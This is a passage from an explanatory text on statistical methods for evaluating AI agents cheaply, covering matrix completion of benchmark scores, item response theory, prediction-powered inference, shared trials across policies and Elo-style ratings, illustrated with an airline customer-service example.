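The table has three strengths and four weights, but only six of these seven numbers are free, because doubling every strength and halving every weight leaves the scores unchanged. A rank-r matrix of M policies and N scenarios has r(M + N − r) free numbers. For the 84 models and 133 benchmarks that Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected, a rank-two matrix would have 11,172 cells but only 2 × (84 + 133 − 2) = 430 free numbers.

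Two full rows and two full columns of that matrix also contain 430 cells. If the matrix had a rank of exactly two, an evaluator could run two models on all 133 benchmarks, run the other 82 models on the same two benchmarks, and normally calculate the remaining 10,742 scores. *The Power of Convex Relaxation* (2009) points out that if there are fewer measured cells than free numbers, infinitely many matrices of the same rank can match the measured scores.

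The measured cells also have to be in the right places. A policy with no scores has an unknown strength, so Candès and Recht require at least one measured cell in every row and column, but even that may not be enough. Suppose the evaluator runs A and B on date changes and refunds, and C on rebooking and false claims. This again gives six cells and covers every row and column, but C shares no scenario with A or B. Doubling C's strength and halving the weights of its two scenarios would give the same six measurements, so the evaluator cannot calculate any of the other cells. Public data have the same problem if two groups of models have results on separate benchmarks.

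*The Algebraic Combinatorial Approach for Low-Rank Matrix Completion* (Király, Theran and Tomioka, 2012) proves that for almost all matrices of a given rank, the positions of the measured cells, not their values, determine which other cells can be completed. An evaluator can therefore check which untested scores a testing plan would allow them to complete before running any tests.

Errors in the measured scores carry over into the predictions. If B's score on date changes is 0.05 too high, its predicted refund score is 0.04 too high. If the evaluator had measured the false-claims column instead, the same error would make the refund prediction 0.10 too high, because the formula would divide by A's score of 0.4 instead of 1.0. Measuring extra cells helps because it gives several ways to calculate the same missing score. Király and colleagues combine these calculations and can estimate how noisy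 the result will be from the positions of the measured cells alone.

### What the recovery theorems require

One way to complete a matrix is to find the lowest-rank matrix that agrees with the measured cells. *The Power of Convex Relaxation* notes that no known algorithm can do this in practical time once the matrix has more than about ten rows and columns.

Candès and Recht replaced the rank with the nuclear norm, which is easier to minimise. Any matrix is a sum of rank-one patterns, each scaled by a number called a singular value. The rank is the number of singular values above zero, and the nuclear norm is their sum. Candès and Recht proved that for most n × n matrices of low rank r, minimising the nuclear norm recovers every cell exactly, with high probability, from about C × n^1.2 × r × log n randomly chosen cells, where C is a constant. As n grows, this becomes a smaller share of the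 n² cells.

Recht (2009), in *A Simpler Approach to Matrix Completion*, gave a bound without unknown constants. If N is the larger of the two dimensions, the number of random cells should be at least

32 × max(μ₁², μ₀) × r(M + N) × β × (ln 2N)²

Here μ₀ and μ₁ describe how concentrated the patterns are and equal 1 at best, and β is a number above 1 that sets the probability of success. For 84 models, 133 benchmarks and rank two, the bound comes to more than 430,000 cells, but the matrix has only 11,172, so the bound guarantees nothing at this size. For a square matrix of rank two, the bound is smaller than the total number of cells only when there are more than 13,000 policies and as many scenarios.

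The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that matrix completion works on smaller matrices, though it may still work. Recht also shows that about N ln N random cells are needed just to hit every row and column, which is 650 for the public matrix. That matrix has 2,604 scores, four times this minimum but far below the bound, so only experiments can show whether they are enough. The theorems' conditions are more useful, because they show where completion can go wrong.

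Low rank means that policies differ in only a few ways. A weakness that all the airline agents share to varying degrees adds only one pattern. But if each agent has its own weakness, the number of patterns grows with the number of agents, and a few scores no longer determine the rest.

The theorems also require that no pattern be concentrated in a few cells. Candès and Recht give the example of a matrix with a single 1 in one corner and zeros everywhere else. Its rank is one, but an evaluator who measured a random 90% of its cells would still have a 10% chance of seeing only zeros. The usual measure of concentration is coherence, which compares the largest share that any one row (or column) has in the patterns with the share it would have if all rows were equally involved. Coherence is 1 when the patterns are spread evenly, and with M policies it can rise to M/r when one pattern belongs to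 a single policy.

A scenario that only one policy fails breaks this condition. Suppose 84 policies pass all 133 scenarios, except for one policy that fails one scenario. The matrix has rank two, but its second pattern occupies a single cell, and the coherence of the rows is at its maximum of 42. An evaluator who ran a random 23.3% of the cells, the share available to Zeng and Papailiopoulos, would miss the failure 76.7% of the time. In those cases, the simplest matrix that fits the results would show every policy passing every scenario.

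Similarly, if one policy behaves differently from all the others across many scenarios, the evaluator has to run that policy on every scenario. *Matrix Completion With Noise* (2009) shows this for a pattern confined to one row. A better algorithm wouldn't help, since *Incoherence-Optimal Matrix Completion* (2013) links the coherence condition to how much information the data contain. It links a further condition, the one behind μ₁, to how hard the computation is.

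Low-rank methods can also lose patterns that several policies share. In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026) studied recommender systems with a majority who like popular items and a minority who like niche ones. They proved that if the system doesn't query a few key ratings, its low-rank estimate can set the minority's liking for niche items to zero. They saw a similar effect in data from the book site Goodreads, where a recommender mostly suggested popular books to readers of niche ones. That recommender was a fine-tuned language model, however, not a low-rank fit. For an evaluator, the minority might be a few specialised agents in a matrix of mostly general-purpose ones.

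Finally, the theorems assume that the measured cells were chosen at random, with every cell equally likely to be chosen. Public scores don't meet this condition, which has serious consequences, discussed separately below.

### Alternating least squares

Zeng and Papailiopoulos tried nuclear norm minimisation on their public matrix but got better predictions from alternating least squares, a standard method in recommender systems.

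Zeng and Papailiopoulos first convert percentage scores to the logit scale, where a score p becomes log(p/(1 − p)). A score of 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 2.2 and 99% becomes 4.6. On the raw scale, scores bunch together near 0 and 100, and adding up a policy's strengths can produce a prediction of 105%. On the logit scale, the same improvement raises one policy from 50% to 60% and another from 90% to 93%, and no sum can exceed 100% when converted back. Scores of exactly 0 or 100 would become infinite, so they move these slightly inwards before converting them. The conversion also affects the rank, since a matrix can have low rank on one scale and high rank on the other.

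The method then subtracts the part of each score that simple averages predict. Each policy gets an offset for how far its scores lie above or below the overall average, and each benchmark gets one for how easy it is. If the overall average is 0 logits, the policy's offset is +1.0, and the benchmark's offset is −0.5, then the prediction so far is 0.5 logits, or 62%. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also rescale every benchmark to the same average and spread, which already removes the benchmark offsets.

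The low-rank part only has to explain what remains, such as a policy that is better at coding than its average suggests. With one factor, the correction for a cell is the policy's strength u times the benchmark's weight v. Neither is known, so the method starts with random weights and calculates the best strengths for them. If a policy's measured scores differ from the offset predictions by e₁, e₂ and so on, its strength is

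u = (v₁e₁ + v₂e₂ + …) / (v₁² + v₂² + … + λ)

The sums include only the benchmarks on which the policy has been tested. Suppose there are three, with weights 1.0, 0.5 and −0.5, and the policy's scores differ from the predictions by 0.6, 0.3 and −0.2. With λ = 0.1, its strength is 0.85/1.6 = 0.53. On an untested benchmark with a weight of 0.8, the correction is 0.8 × 0.53 = 0.42, which raises the prediction from 0.5 to 0.92 logits, or from 62% to 72%.

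After calculating all the strengths, the method holds them fixed and recalculates the weights, using the same formula with strengths and weights swapped. It alternates between the two until the values stop changing. The method minimises the sum of the squared errors on the measured cells plus λ times the sum of the squared strengths and weights, and no step can increase this total. With two factors, each policy has two strengths, and each step solves two equations at once. Different starting weights can lead to different solutions, so Zeng and Papailiopoulos average the results of ten random starts.

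The λ term, called regularisation, stops the method from estimating a large strength from little data. Suppose a policy has only one score, 0.3 above the offset prediction, on a benchmark with a weight of 0.1. Without regularisation its strength would be 0.3/0.1 = 3, which would raise the prediction for a benchmark with a weight of 1 by three logits. With λ = 0.1 the strength is 0.27.

To compare methods, Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid known scores and measured the median error as a percentage of the true score:

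| Method | Median error |
|---|---|
| Alternating least squares with offsets, logit scale | 7.77% |
| The same on raw scores | 8.25% |
| Nuclear norm minimisation, logit scale | 10.97% |
| Low-rank factors without offsets, logit scale | 13.07% |

Each method had its own tuned settings, so the differences between their results don't isolate the effect of any one component. Still, the model without offsets did much worse, even though it could use up to five factors. The logit transform made a smaller difference.

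### Item response theory

When the results are individual passes and failures, evaluators often use item response theory (IRT), which comes from educational testing. Each policy i has an ability θ_i. Each question j has a difficulty b_j and a discrimination a_j, which says how sharply it separates weak policies from strong ones. The probability that the policy answers correctly is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−a_j(θ_i − b_j)))

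With a discrimination of 1, a policy of ability 1 has an 88% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty −1, a 50% chance at difficulty 1, and a 5% chance at difficulty 4.

Taking the logit of both sides gives logit(p) = a_jθ_i − a_jb_j. This is the policy's strength times the question's weight, plus an offset for the question, so IRT is a one-factor model on the logit scale. Unlike the method above, IRT is fitted directly to passes and failures, and it needs no special treatment for scores of 0 or 100. *Probabilistic low-rank matrix completion on finite alphabets* (Lafond, Klopp and colleagues, 2014) analyses a version with any number of factors.

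IRT also shows which questions say most about a policy's ability. Two things matter: how fast the chance of success changes with ability, and how noisy the result is. The rate of change is a × p(1 − p), and a single pass or failure has a variance of p(1 − p). Statisticians define the information in a result as the square of the rate of change divided by the variance, which gives

information = a²p²(1 − p)² / (p(1 − p)) = a²p(1 − p)

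This is largest when p is one half:

| Chance of success | Information (a = 1) | Questions needed to match one at even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 1 |
| 80% or 20% | 0.16 | 1.6 |
| 90% or 10% | 0.09 | 2.8 |
| 99% or 1% | 0.0099 | 25 |

Information adds up across questions, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one over the square root of the total. It is 0.2 after 100 questions that the policy has a 50% chance of passing, but 1.0 after 100 questions that it has a 99% chance of passing. Questions that the policy almost always passes provide little information because a slightly better or worse policy would almost always pass them too. Doubling a question's discrimination quadruples the information it provides.

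Results are noisiest when a model has even odds of success, but they also respond most to ability at that point, and the formula squares that response. At the other extreme, the Lean theorems that none of the nine models could prove did not help distinguish between them.

To pick informative questions, the evaluator needs estimates of each question's difficulty and discrimination from earlier policies, and a rough idea of the new policy's ability. A question that a weak policy has an even chance of answering correctly may be far too easy for a strong one.

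A scenario that policies handle safely 99% of the time carries almost no information about ability (θ), but the evaluator may be looking for the failures in the other 1%. With positive discriminations, IRT also assumes that the stronger of two policies is more likely to pass each question, so it cannot represent the case where B handles date changes better than C but is worse at refusing false claims.

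### A small average error can hide a large one

Most theoretical results for noisy scores bound the average squared error over the whole matrix. Lafond and colleagues prove such a bound for passes and failures, and it weakens as success probabilities approach 0 or 1, where each result carries less information. A small average error can still leave a large error in a given cell. A method that predicted 11,171 of the 11,172 cells perfectly and missed the last by 100 points would have a root-mean-square error of 0.95 points and a median error of zero.

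Király and colleagues estimate the error of a single cell, but they assume that the low-rank pattern holds there. In the airline table, their method would also predict 0.32 for B on false claims.

Matrices with more structure allow a guarantee for every cell. In *Bandit Approaches to Preference Learning Problems with Multiple Populations*, Bhargava, Ganti and Nowak (2016) studied how to choose the best pair of advertisements to show to a mixed audience. Their table has the same advertisements as rows and columns and is positive semi-definite, so the square of any entry is at most the product of the two diagonal entries in its row and column. An off-diagonal entry can therefore be large only if at least one of those diagonal entries is also large, so measuring the diagonal shows which rows might contain something new. Their algorithm recovers a table of K advertisements and rank r exactly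 from at most K(r + 1) well-chosen cells. When the rank is only approximately low, a second algorithm bounds the error in every cell if the patterns it leaves out are small enough.

A table of policies and scenarios has no such diagonal. Tables of policies playing against each other generally don't have this property either, although low-rank completion can still be useful for them, as a later section describes.

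### Scores that are missing for a reason

Mao, Wong and Chen (2018), in *Matrix Completion under Low-Rank Missing Mechanism*, call the assumption that entries are missing uniformly at random "often unrealistic". For example, people mostly rate the films they liked or disliked most. Developers have similar reasons to publish only some scores.

Suppose five equally capable models would score 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 on a benchmark, and their developers publish only scores above 55. The published average is 70, so a method based on averages predicts 70 for the two missing models, which is 30 and 20 points too high. Testing the method on the published scores doesn't reveal the problem. If the evaluator hides each published score in turn and predicts it from the average of the other two, the errors are 15, 0 and 15 points. The average error in this test is 10 points, compared with 25 for the unpublished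 scores.

If some cells are more likely to be measured than others, the evaluator can correct for this by weighting, as in importance sampling. A cell that had a one-in-ten chance of being measured counts ten times, to represent similar cells that stayed blank. Nobody knows these chances for public data, so Mao and colleagues estimate them from the pattern of gaps, which they assume also depends on a few hidden factors. In a set of song ratings from Yahoo, their first estimates made the most likely rating about 24,000 times as likely to be observed as the least likely. With weights that uneven, a few ratings can dominate the result and make it unstable, so Mao and colleagues limit how extreme the estimates can be.

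Weighting has two further limits. Lafond and colleagues require every cell to have some chance of being measured, a condition that fails if evaluators never run their most expensive agents on the most expensive benchmarks. Mao and colleagues assume that the random error in a score does not affect whether the score appears in the data. A developer who runs a benchmark, gets an unlucky result and leaves it out of the announcement violates this assumption, and we cannot tell how often that happens from the pattern of gaps alone.

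### A good fit does not establish the rank

The six measured cells of the airline table fit a rank-one pattern perfectly whether B's score on false claims is 0.32 or 0, but if it is 0, the full table has rank two. A close fit to the measured cells therefore doesn't show that the blank cells follow the same pattern.

Predicting hidden scores is a stricter test, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that rank two predicted them best in the public matrix, as a later section describes. But the best rank for prediction depends on how much data there is. Moving from rank two to rank three would increase the free parameters from 430 to 642, all estimated from the same 2,604 scores. Including a third pattern that affects only a few models could make the average prediction worse even if the pattern is real, because estimating it adds noise to the other predictions. The rank that predicts best can therefore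 be lower than the true rank, and the patterns it leaves out may be the unusual behaviour that an evaluator most wants to find.

An evaluator has to run some of the 8,568 unfilled cells to learn about them. If those cells are chosen at random, the results can also be used to correct the average of the predictions (see the next section).

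## Correcting predicted scores with real tests

Suppose the airline has 1,000 test prompts and has used older policies' scores to predict how a new policy will do on each one. The predictions average 0.70. To check them, the evaluator picks 100 prompts at random and runs the policy on those. It scores 0.66, but the predictions for the same 100 prompts average 0.74, so they are 0.08 too high. If they are about 0.08 too high on the whole list as well, the policy's true average is

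0.70 − (0.74 − 0.66) = 0.62

This is prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) for fields such as genomics and astronomy. Survey statisticians already knew the formula as the difference estimator, as Mani, Xu and colleagues point out in *No Free Lunch* (2025). The evaluator can also get the same answer by starting from the measured score of 0.66. The predictions average 0.04 higher on the sample than on the full list, so the sample was probably a bit too easy, and the evaluator subtracts 0.04 from the measured score.

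A more obvious approach, called imputation, keeps the 100 real scores and fills in the other 900 with predictions. The predictions add up to 700 points, 74 of them on the tested prompts, so the estimate is (66 + 626)/1,000 = 0.692. This corrects the predictions only on the tested prompts. In general, the bias of imputation is the average prediction error on the untested prompts times their share of the list, here about 0.08 × 0.9 = 0.072.

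PPI has no such bias because, on average, the mean error on a random sample equals the mean error on the whole list. This is true however bad the predictions are, though bad predictions make the estimate noisier.

### How much good predictions help

The average of all 1,000 predictions involves no sampling, so the only noise in the PPI estimate comes from measuring the prediction error on 100 prompts. If the errors vary less from prompt to prompt than the scores do, PPI is more precise than the ordinary average.

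The evaluator can also apply only part of the correction:

estimate = 0.66 − λ × (0.74 − 0.70)

With λ = 0 this is the ordinary average of the tested prompts, and with λ = 1 it is PPI. The term in brackets is a control variate, a quantity that is zero on average but tends to be high or low when the estimate is. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) gives the standard result that the best λ multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the control variate and the ordinary estimate. For a simple random sample, this is the correlation between predicted and true scores:

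| Correlation of predictions with true scores | Interval narrower by | Equivalent increase in tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5% | 1.1 times |
| 0.5 | 13% | 1.3 times |
| 0.7 | 29% | 2.0 times |
| 0.9 | 56% | 5.3 times |

Moderately good predictions therefore save little testing. The table applies when the evaluator cares only about the 1,000 prompts. If the prompts stand for a larger population, the predictions cannot remove the random error from drawing the list, and the factor becomes 1 − (1 − f)ρ², where f is the share of the list that the evaluator tests.

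Cheap tests can replace predictions. *Sim2Val* (2025) combines a few expensive tests with many runs of a cheaper substitute. The airline could have human testers play customers in 100 conversations, and have a language model play them in those 100 and 900 more. The gain again depends on the correlation between the two kinds of test and on the number of cheap runs.

The choice of λ matters when predictions are poor. If they vary as much as the true scores but correlate with them at only 0.3, full PPI (λ = 1) has 1.4 times the variance of the ordinary average. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) therefore estimates λ from the tested prompts, and says the resulting intervals "always improve on classical intervals".

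Mani and colleagues show that this holds only in large samples. With few tests, the estimate of λ is noisy and can add more error than the predictions remove. For normally distributed data, PPI++ beats the ordinary average only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.24 for 20 tests and 0.10 for 100. They also find that intervals tend to be too narrow when the same tests determine both λ and the estimate. Splitting the tests into two halves fixes this but raises the thresholds to 0.35 and 0.14. Using PPI++ carries little risk with 100 tests, but with 20 an evaluator should have some prior reason to trust the predictions.

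### Matrix completion as the predictor

The 100 tested scores are also the best evidence for predicting the new policy's other scores. But if the evaluator fits the predictions to them, the errors on those prompts will look too small. In the extreme case, the method reproduces the tested scores exactly, so the measured error is zero and PPI makes no correction.

Zrnic and Candès solve this problem in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) by splitting the tested prompts into groups and predicting each group's scores with a model fitted to the other groups. Each error is then measured on a score that was not used to fit the model, and every test still contributes to both the predictions and the correction.

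*CollabEval* (2026), by Fisch, Deutsch and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research, combines this with the matrix completion described in the previous section. It uses anchor models, which already have scores on most of the prompts, and target models, which the evaluator has run on only a random fraction of them. A target might do about as well as one anchor on maths and as well as another on creative writing. Matrix completion can detect both similarities, whereas comparing the target with either anchor alone would miss one of them.

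CollabEval splits the tested prompts into ten groups. For each group, it hides the scores of all the target models on those prompts and fills in the matrix from the remaining scores. Each tested prompt gets the prediction made while its group was hidden, and each untested prompt gets the average of all ten predictions. CollabEval then applies the correction with an estimated λ. Earlier uses of PPI in AI evaluation replaced expensive human ratings with cheap automatic ones but still required running the model on every prompt, whereas CollabEval runs the target models only on the tested prompts.

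For a single model, the variance of the estimate is

Var(scores)/n − (1/n − 1/N) × λ² × Var(predictions)

with n tests on a list of N prompts. If the predictions turn out to be unrelated to the scores, λ goes to zero and the formula becomes the ordinary one. For the difference between two models, the method also takes into account how their scores and predictions vary together, and it chooses the two values of λ jointly, because the best correction for each model alone may not be the best for the gap between them.

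Fisch and colleagues tested the method on five benchmarks, by resampling the prompts 10,000 times and hiding some of the known scores. The table shows how much narrower the intervals for single models were than ordinary ones when half the scores were available:

| Benchmark | Task | Models | Interval narrower by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQA | Answering questions with supporting evidence | 21, two at a time as targets | 17.3% |
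| WMT24++ | Translating into 55 languages | 15, two at a time as targets | 12.9% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | Following instructions | 17 targets, 204 anchors | 11.5% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions | 6 targets, 102 anchors | 10.6% |
| SWE-bench | Repairing software | 12, one or two at a time as targets | 10.5% |

The intervals were 12.5% narrower on average, which is equivalent to running about 1.3 times as many tests. The gain is larger when the evaluator tests only 10% to 20% of the prompts, because more predictions are then available for each test. At these fractions, the intervals were over 20% narrower on average, equivalent to almost 1.6 times as many tests, and over 30% narrower on AQA, equivalent to about twice as many. With a 20% reduction, the airline could run 128 trials instead of 200 for the same precision. At the HAL price of $3.26 per trial, this would save $235 per policy.

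For the difference between two target models, the average reduction also exceeded 30% relative to ordinary estimates from two separate samples, with the largest reductions on WMT24++ and AQA. Some of that reduction comes from running both models on the same prompts, which an evaluator can do without any predictions, but CollabEval also improved on the ordinary paired estimate.

The intervals were meant to contain the true average 90% of the time, and they came close to this even when the evaluator tested less than a fifth of the prompts. Plain imputation did not come close to that rate, and its squared error was sometimes larger than that of the ordinary average. CollabEval had smaller errors than PPI when PPI used each prompt's average anchor score as its prediction. It also had smaller errors than Anchor Points, which tests a few prompts chosen to represent the rest. Anchor Points sometimes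 did well with larger samples, but its results varied a lot between benchmarks.

Fisch and colleagues also compared ways of completing the matrix. With half the scores available, a rank-one matrix narrowed the intervals by 7.6% on average and a rank-16 matrix by 12.5%. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that rank two predicted best, but they had only 2,604 scores for whole benchmarks, while CollabEval uses thousands of scores on individual prompts. Item response theory, which represents each model's ability as a single number, narrowed the intervals by only 1.7% on MMLU and 5.9% on SWE-bench. A poor choice of method is less serious here than in ordinary matrix completion, because it widens the interval but doesn't bias the estimate.

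### Testing uncertain prompts more often

CollabEval chooses its prompts uniformly at random. In *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, Wu, Nair and Candès (2026) instead test prompts more often when their results are hard to predict. If p is the predicted chance of success, the best probability of testing a prompt is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), assuming the predictions are accurate. The evaluator should then test a prompt with a 99% chance of success about a fifth as often as one with a 50% chance. To keep the estimate unbiased, a prediction error on the easier prompt counts about five times as much. The method updates its predictions after every test, and early on it also favours prompts that reveal the most about the new model. A later section covers a simpler weighted estimator from Zhang, Dorner and Hardt.

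Wu and colleagues had scores for about 4,400 models on some 21,600 questions, and used the older half of the models to predict the newer half. Their method matched the precision of uniform sampling that used four to five times as many tests. It did 1.8 to 2.4 times as well as the strongest alternative, even though they chose the alternatives' settings after seeing the results. These gains depended on having many historical scores. With only 0.1% of those scores, the advantage was small. On a benchmark with no historical scores, the method borrowed patterns from another benchmark, and the gain was at most 1.32 times.

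Unlike Fisch and colleagues, Wu and colleagues estimate a model's average on a fixed list of questions. They choose which of these questions to test at random, so they don't have to assume that the list itself is a random sample from a larger population. This is more realistic for most benchmarks, but the result applies only to the questions on the list.

An evaluator may also want to stop as soon as the answer is clear. Ordinary intervals aren't valid in that case, because someone who checks after every test has many chances to be misled by a lucky streak. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same kind of predictions to build intervals that remain valid whenever the evaluator stops.

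### When the correction can mislead

The correction works only if the evaluator chooses prompts at random, or at least with known probabilities. Suppose the airline runs the 100 shortest prompts first and finds predictions 0.08 too high, as before. If half the list consists of long prompts on which the predictions are 0.20 too high, the average error is 0.14. The policy's true average is then 0.56, not 0.62, and running more short prompts wouldn't reveal the difference.

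The intervals also rely on large-sample theory. Wu and colleagues found in experiments that coverage fell less than one percentage point short of 95% even with a few hundred tests, but this isn't guaranteed. When they tried a simple bound that holds for any sample size, 1,200 tests gave a margin of ±1.57, which is useless on a scale from 0 to 1. The margin is wide because a single result from a rarely chosen question can count up to 20 times as much as an ordinary one. With uniform sampling and no predictions, Hoeffding's inequality gives ±0.04 for the same number of tests.

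Small samples are especially risky when failures are rare. Suppose the predicted chance of success is 99% on every prompt and the policy passes all 100 tests. Every prediction is too low by 0.01, so plain PPI gives an estimate of 100% with a standard error of zero. The ordinary formula also gives a standard error of zero, so using predictions doesn't fix the problem. By the rule of three, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3%.

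Finally, the correction adjusts an average but doesn't identify which predictions are wrong. An average error of 0.08 could mean that every prediction is slightly too high, or that the policy fails completely on 80 prompts where the predicted score was 1. The corrected average is 0.62 in both cases. An evaluator who wants to know how the policy handles false claims has to test those claims and correct their average separately, with fewer tests available.

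Rankings need the same caution, because CollabEval's 95% interval is valid for only one model or one difference at a time. If the evaluator wants 95% confidence that all 40 policies' intervals are right at once, a standard correction makes each about 65% wider, which more than cancels the narrowing gained from the predictions.

### One trial for several policies

An evaluator can also save trials by using the same trial for several policies. Asking a policy for its next step often takes much less work than finding out what happens when the policy takes that step. If a payment fails during a rebooking, the airline can easily ask all 40 policies what they would do next, but it may need a human tester to play the customer to find out how well a step works.

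Say 25 of the policies would refund the fare and the other 15 would hand the customer to a colleague. The evaluator can try each action 200 times, which takes 400 trials and gives every policy 200 relevant results. Testing the policies separately, 200 times each, would take 8,000 trials.

If policies choose partly at random, the evaluator can reweight the results of shared trials, as in importance sampling. For example, if the shared trials use refunds half the time and handovers the other half, and policy A would use refunds 80% of the time, each refund counts 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 times in A's average and each handover counts 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 times. This works only if the shared trials include every action that A might take.

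*Explore Once, Evaluate Many* (Dragazis, Chen and Pacchiano, 2026) extends this to policies that choose different actions. It describes each combination of situation and action by d numbers, called features, and assumes the expected score is a weighted sum of them. For the airline, the features might include the size of the refund and the customer's waiting time. The weights are the same for all policies, so a trial of one action also helps predict the results of others.

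The PRISMA algorithm first queries every policy for the actions it would take in a shared set of situations, without carrying them out. It uses the answers to choose a mixture of policies that keeps uncertainty low even for the hardest policy to evaluate. It then runs this mixture, with one action per situation, fits the weights to the scores, and calculates each policy's expected score from its average features. The number of trials grows only with the logarithm of the number of policies. Going from 40 policies to 1,600 doubles this logarithm, from 3.7 to 7.4, whereas testing each policy separately would require at least 40 times as many trials as before. The number of queries, which need no trials, still grows in proportion to the number of policies.

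However, the constants in the guarantee are very large. With 40 policies, five features, bounds of 1 on the sizes of the features and weights, and a target margin of five points at 95% confidence, the algorithm's formula requires about 150 million trials. Testing the 40 policies separately requires only about 59,000, by Hoeffding's inequality. Under these assumptions, PRISMA's guarantee requires fewer trials than separate testing only above about 80,000 policies. Dragazis and colleagues give proofs but no experiments, so we don't know how many trials the algorithm would need in practice.

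The linear assumption also reintroduces the risk of bias. If no feature records whether a claim is false, the fitted weights cannot distinguish a justified refund from a fraudulent one, and a policy that pays every false claim will get too high a score. The evaluator could correct this with PPI by running a random sample of real trials for each policy, but that would mean running more trials than prediction alone requires.

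### Why sharing is harder in long interactions

So far each policy has made only one choice. In a long interaction, each action affects what happens next, so the policies soon face different situations. If two policies choose the same action 95% of the time, they make the same 50 choices in a row only 8% of the time.

Reweighting can in principle correct for this by multiplying the ratios for all the steps, but the product becomes extremely variable. Suppose that at every step policy A retries a payment with probability 0.6 and policy B with probability 0.5, and that both otherwise hand it over. When the evaluator uses B's trials to assess A, each retry has a ratio of 1.2 and each handover 0.8. The average squared ratio is 1.04, so the average squared weight is 1.48 after ten steps and about 50 after 100. At 100 steps, the evaluator needs roughly 50 trials of B to learn as much about A as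 from one trial of A, even though the two policies are very similar. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) describes this exponential growth and a method that avoids it by comparing how often the policies reach each state instead of multiplying ratios along the whole path.

*Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) shows that when interactions have a fixed length, this approach isn't guaranteed to reduce the variance, and neither is weighting each reward only by the choices made before it. The paper also gives conditions under which both methods do reduce it.

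Similar policies can still share some trials. *Efficient Multi-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that evaluating more policies need not take more trials if the policies are similar enough, and an evaluator can check that similarity beforehand with existing data. *Multiple-policy Evaluation via Density Estimation* (2024) designs shared trials for environments with a finite number of states, using rough estimates of how often each policy visits each state.

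A language-model agent rarely returns to the same state, because its state includes the whole conversation so far. Another method, which Dragazis and colleagues attribute to Dann and co-authors, reuses a step for every policy that would take the same action at that point. Two customer-service agents can share steps until their replies differ. The customer may then respond differently too, so the evaluator has to run the rest of each conversation separately.

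## Testing policies against one another

In some of the airline's scenarios, a partner system takes over part of the work. If the partners are also policies under test, the same policies fill the rows and columns of the score matrix, and the matrix becomes what game theorists call a payoff table. The game can be a contest, a negotiation or a shared task.

With K players and n policies available to each, there are n^K line-ups, and the payoff table records each player's average payoff in each. Ten policies make 100 line-ups in a two-player game, 1,000 with three players and 100,000 with five. Giving each of five players an eleventh policy would add 61,051 line-ups, whereas adding a policy to an ordinary score matrix would add one row. Each game can also be slow. In *Estimating α-Rank by Maximizing Information Gain*, Rashid, Zhang and Ciosek (2021) say that a game of chess between programs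 takes about 40 minutes and a full game of the video game Dota 2 takes up to two hours.

### Why one strength number per policy is not enough

The simplest way to fill the gaps in a two-player table is to give each policy a strength w and assume that policy i beats policy j with probability w_i/(w_i + w_j). The odds of i beating j are then w_i/w_j, so the table of odds has rank one. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, A should beat C at 6 to 1, or 86% of the time. If the odds were known exactly, nine pairings linking ten policies would determine the other 36. Levy, Vahid and Giryes (2018), in *Ranking Recovery from Limited Comparisons using Low-Rank Matrix Completion*, ranked national football teams this way from seven and a half years of results, and report that their ranking predicted future matches better than FIFA's.

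Elo ratings, which come from chess, make the same assumption on a logarithmic scale. A player with rating r_i beats one with rating r_j with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((r_j − r_i)/400))

so a lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time. After each game, both ratings move in proportion to how far the result was from the prediction. With the common factor of 32, a win for this favourite moves each rating by 32 × 0.36 = 11.5 points.

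In rock-paper-scissors, each option beats one rival and loses to the other. All three get the same Elo rating, which predicts a 50% chance of winning for either side in every pairing, although each outcome is certain. This pattern, where A beats B and B beats C but C beats A, is called intransitivity, and it means an evaluator can't infer the third result from the first two.

Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, found such a circle among programs that play Go. They compared Elo with an extended version on eight programs, seven versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo and an older program called Zen. Three of the eight beat each other in a circle:

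| Pairing | Actual win rate of the first program | Elo | Extended Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo with value network v AlphaGo with policy network | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| AlphaGo with policy network v Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen v AlphaGo with value network | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo predicts the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. Its predictions of how often a program wins overall can still be right, because the ratings converge to values at which each program's predicted total of wins equals its actual total. Many different payoff tables have the same totals, and Elo gives them all the same ratings.

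The extended version gives each policy two more numbers, x and y, and predicts a win rate whose logit is

r_i − r_j + (x_i y_j − y_i x_j)

The ratings are on the logit scale. The term in brackets changes sign when the two policies swap places, so it raises one policy's chances by as much as it lowers the other's. If x and y are coordinates, and rock, paper and scissors sit a third of a turn apart on a circle of radius 1.6, the formula gives each winner a 90% chance. The table of these corrections has rank two, so low-rank methods can represent such a cycle if they allow more than one factor. The formula fits the Go results well, but it uses three numbers for each of eight programs to fit only 28 pairings, so the good fit is weak evidence about unplayed matches.

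### Ranking policies that beat each other in a circle

If no policy beats all the others, the evaluator has to decide what a ranking should mean. One option is to rank policies by their average result against the pool, but that depends on which policies are in the pool. Suppose the pool contains rock, paper and scissors, with rock entered twice. If a win scores +1 and a loss scores −1, paper totals +1 because it beats both rocks and loses to scissors, while scissors totals −1. Paper leads only because of the duplicate. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that Elo ratings have the same weakness, since adding copies of an opponent that a policy beats will raise that policy's rating.

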